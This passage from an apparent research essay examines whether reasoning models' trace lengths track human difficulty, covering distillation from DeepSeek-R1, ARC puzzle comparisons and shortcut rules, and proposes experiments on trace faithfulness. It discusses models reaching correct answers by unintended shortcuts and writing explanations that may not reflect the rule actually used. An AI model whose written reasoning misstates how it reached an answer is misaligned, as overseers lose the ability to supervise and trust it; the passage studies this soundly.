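| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six smaller models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Distillation made the six models more accurate, but the length of their reasoning matched how difficult people found the problems less closely. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models copied the teacher's wordiness without learning when a problem needs more work, and that the human-like pattern comes from reinforcement learning. The second conclusion is doubtful because the correlation between reasoning length and human difficulty was already 0.53 for the six models before they were trained to write long traces, and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.

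Their explanation of how the match was lost also has a mathematical problem. They argue that the students multiply the length of their earlier responses by a fixed factor of about 2.44, regardless of difficulty. But they calculate each correlation from the logarithm of the length C, and

log(2.44 C) = log 2.44 + log C

A correlation stays the same if every value is increased by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number. If distillation had only multiplied every length by 2.44, the correlation would still be 0.53. The students must have lengthened their reasoning much more on some problems than on others, in a way that did not follow human difficulty. The factor of 2.44 doesn't show this because it is calculated from each model's average number of tokens per correct answer.

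The distilled models imitated another model, so the experiment doesn't directly test training on human traces. A person's transcript tends to be longer when the problem takes longer to solve, and a model trained on such transcripts might learn this pattern. But R1's traces already tracked human difficulty fairly well, and the models distilled from R1 still didn't preserve that relationship.

### What length does and does not measure

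Critics of the original finding doubt that token counts measure effort. Hu and Wang report that Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and saw little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long traces even for problems as easy as 2 + 2.

Hu and Wang tested whether the same setting affects the match with people. They ran two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort, and found an average correlation of about 0.51 each time. This is weak evidence that the setting doesn't matter, because changing it hardly affected the length of the arithmetic traces and had only a modest effect on the other traces. Their separate test of what makes arithmetic hard is more informative. Carrying a digit slowed people down significantly when the problem used numerals, but not when it used words, and the larger model's traces had the same pattern.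 This is hard to explain by a general tendency to write more on longer problems.

Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models from scratch on records of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes. The number of operations A* needs to solve a maze gives an exact measure of its difficulty. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, the length of the model's trace was only loosely related to this number, and the relationship appeared mainly where the mazes were close to the training examples. So a model can imitate the record of a search without its trace length reflecting the work the search would take.

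A longer trace doesn't always mean better reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies several problems from the AIME mathematics competition on which R1's accuracy first rose and then fell as its traces grew longer.

On ARC, trace length only weakly matches human time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analysed the released data from de Varda and colleagues' study, which includes people's attempts from H-ARC. Across the puzzles, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 in five reasoning models. Grid size could partly explain even this weak correlation, because a model has 900 cells to write out for a 30-by-30 grid and only nine for a 3-by-3 grid, while a person can see either at a glance.

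Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models produced longer traces when they failed. In Wang's combined analysis, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale; e^−0.66 = 0.52).

One explanation is that some people give up quickly when they see no way forward, while models keep writing. The human editing logs partly support this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard without success. The models' failed traces also contained more expressions of doubt than successful traces of similar length.

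These comparisons are limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once, so they compare different models on a puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. Wang found a similar pattern in intuitive reasoning, but the results for relational reasoning were mixed, with only five to eight errors per model. Still, the analysis shows that people and models can find the same puzzles hard but respond to the difficulty differently. It also shows that a shared process isn't always desirable, since few developers would want a solver to learn to give up when people do.

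### Correct grids from unintended rules

The rule a model uses to reach an answer is more direct evidence of how it reasons than the time it takes. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers led by Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Such a shortcut uses a feature that the puzzle's designer did not intend to matter to produce the expected grid.

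The small puzzle from the first section allows one. Its demonstrations extend a 2 down the left column and a 3 down the right column, and the test has a 4 in the middle. A solver that treats the digits as numbers might infer that 2 fills the left column, 3 fills the right column and every other colour fills the middle. This rule fits both demonstrations and gives the correct answer to the test. New inputs show the difference:

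| Top row of the input | Column filled by the intended rule | Column filled by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 4 0 | middle | middle |
| 2 0 0 | left | left |
| 4 0 0 | left | middle |
| 0 0 2 | right | left |

Researchers could ask the solver to state its rule and compare that with the intended one. This is quick, but it works only if the stated rule is the one the solver actually used. A model trained on human explanations might write "the colour extends downwards" because people write such sentences, even if it used a shortcut to produce the grid.

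New inputs avoid this problem because they test what the solver does. If the colour and column are chosen at random, the shortcut gives the right answer a third of the time, so it would solve four new inputs in a row only about once in 81 attempts. Hodel's generators already produce such inputs for the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The solver should receive the new inputs with the two original demonstrations and no feedback, or it could learn the intended rule during the test.

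People should take the same test, because they also find unintended rules. Even a solver that consistently applies the intended rule may not have found it as a person would. A solver that searches through thousands of programs could give the same answers as one that notices the pattern at once, but the two might find different puzzles difficult and make different mistakes along the way.

### How to connect the three properties

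None of these studies measures both resemblance and faithfulness in the same models. Researchers could do this by training copies of one base model on different records of the ARC-AGI-3 games. One copy would learn from people's actions and spoken thoughts, another from model traces of similar length, and a third from the human actions paired with thoughts from unrelated games. The third copy would show whether human-sounding text has any effect when it doesn't fit the actions. There are only 144 completed human games, so researchers would probably need more recordings, and they should keep some games out of training for testing.

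The researchers could measure resemblance by having people judge whether each trace came from a person, without telling them its source. They could measure faithfulness by editing one belief in the trace in the middle of a game. If a trace says an enemy follows the player, they could change it to say the enemy stays still. A model that uses its written thoughts should then stop planning a detour, at least until it sees the enemy move. Edits to irrelevant details should have much less effect.

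Researchers would also need to introduce influences that the trace might not mention, as in the loan experiment. For example, the largest object could always win during training, so that a model might learn to choose by size. In the tests, they could vary size separately from the real rule and check whether the trace mentioned size whenever it affected the choice.

Shared process is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to find situations where the recorded people tend to act differently from an efficient search program, and see which of the two the model resembles. They could also look inside the model for a representation of its current hypothesis, much as Jiao and colleagues read chess concepts from Maia-2. If changing that representation altered both the written thought and the next action, the thought would be a good guide to the computation. If the hypotheses also appeared and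 changed in an order similar to people's, that would be some evidence that the model reasons as people do.

If the copy trained on human traces resembled people more closely but responded to edits no better than the other copies, the training would have changed its style without making its reasoning easier to supervise.
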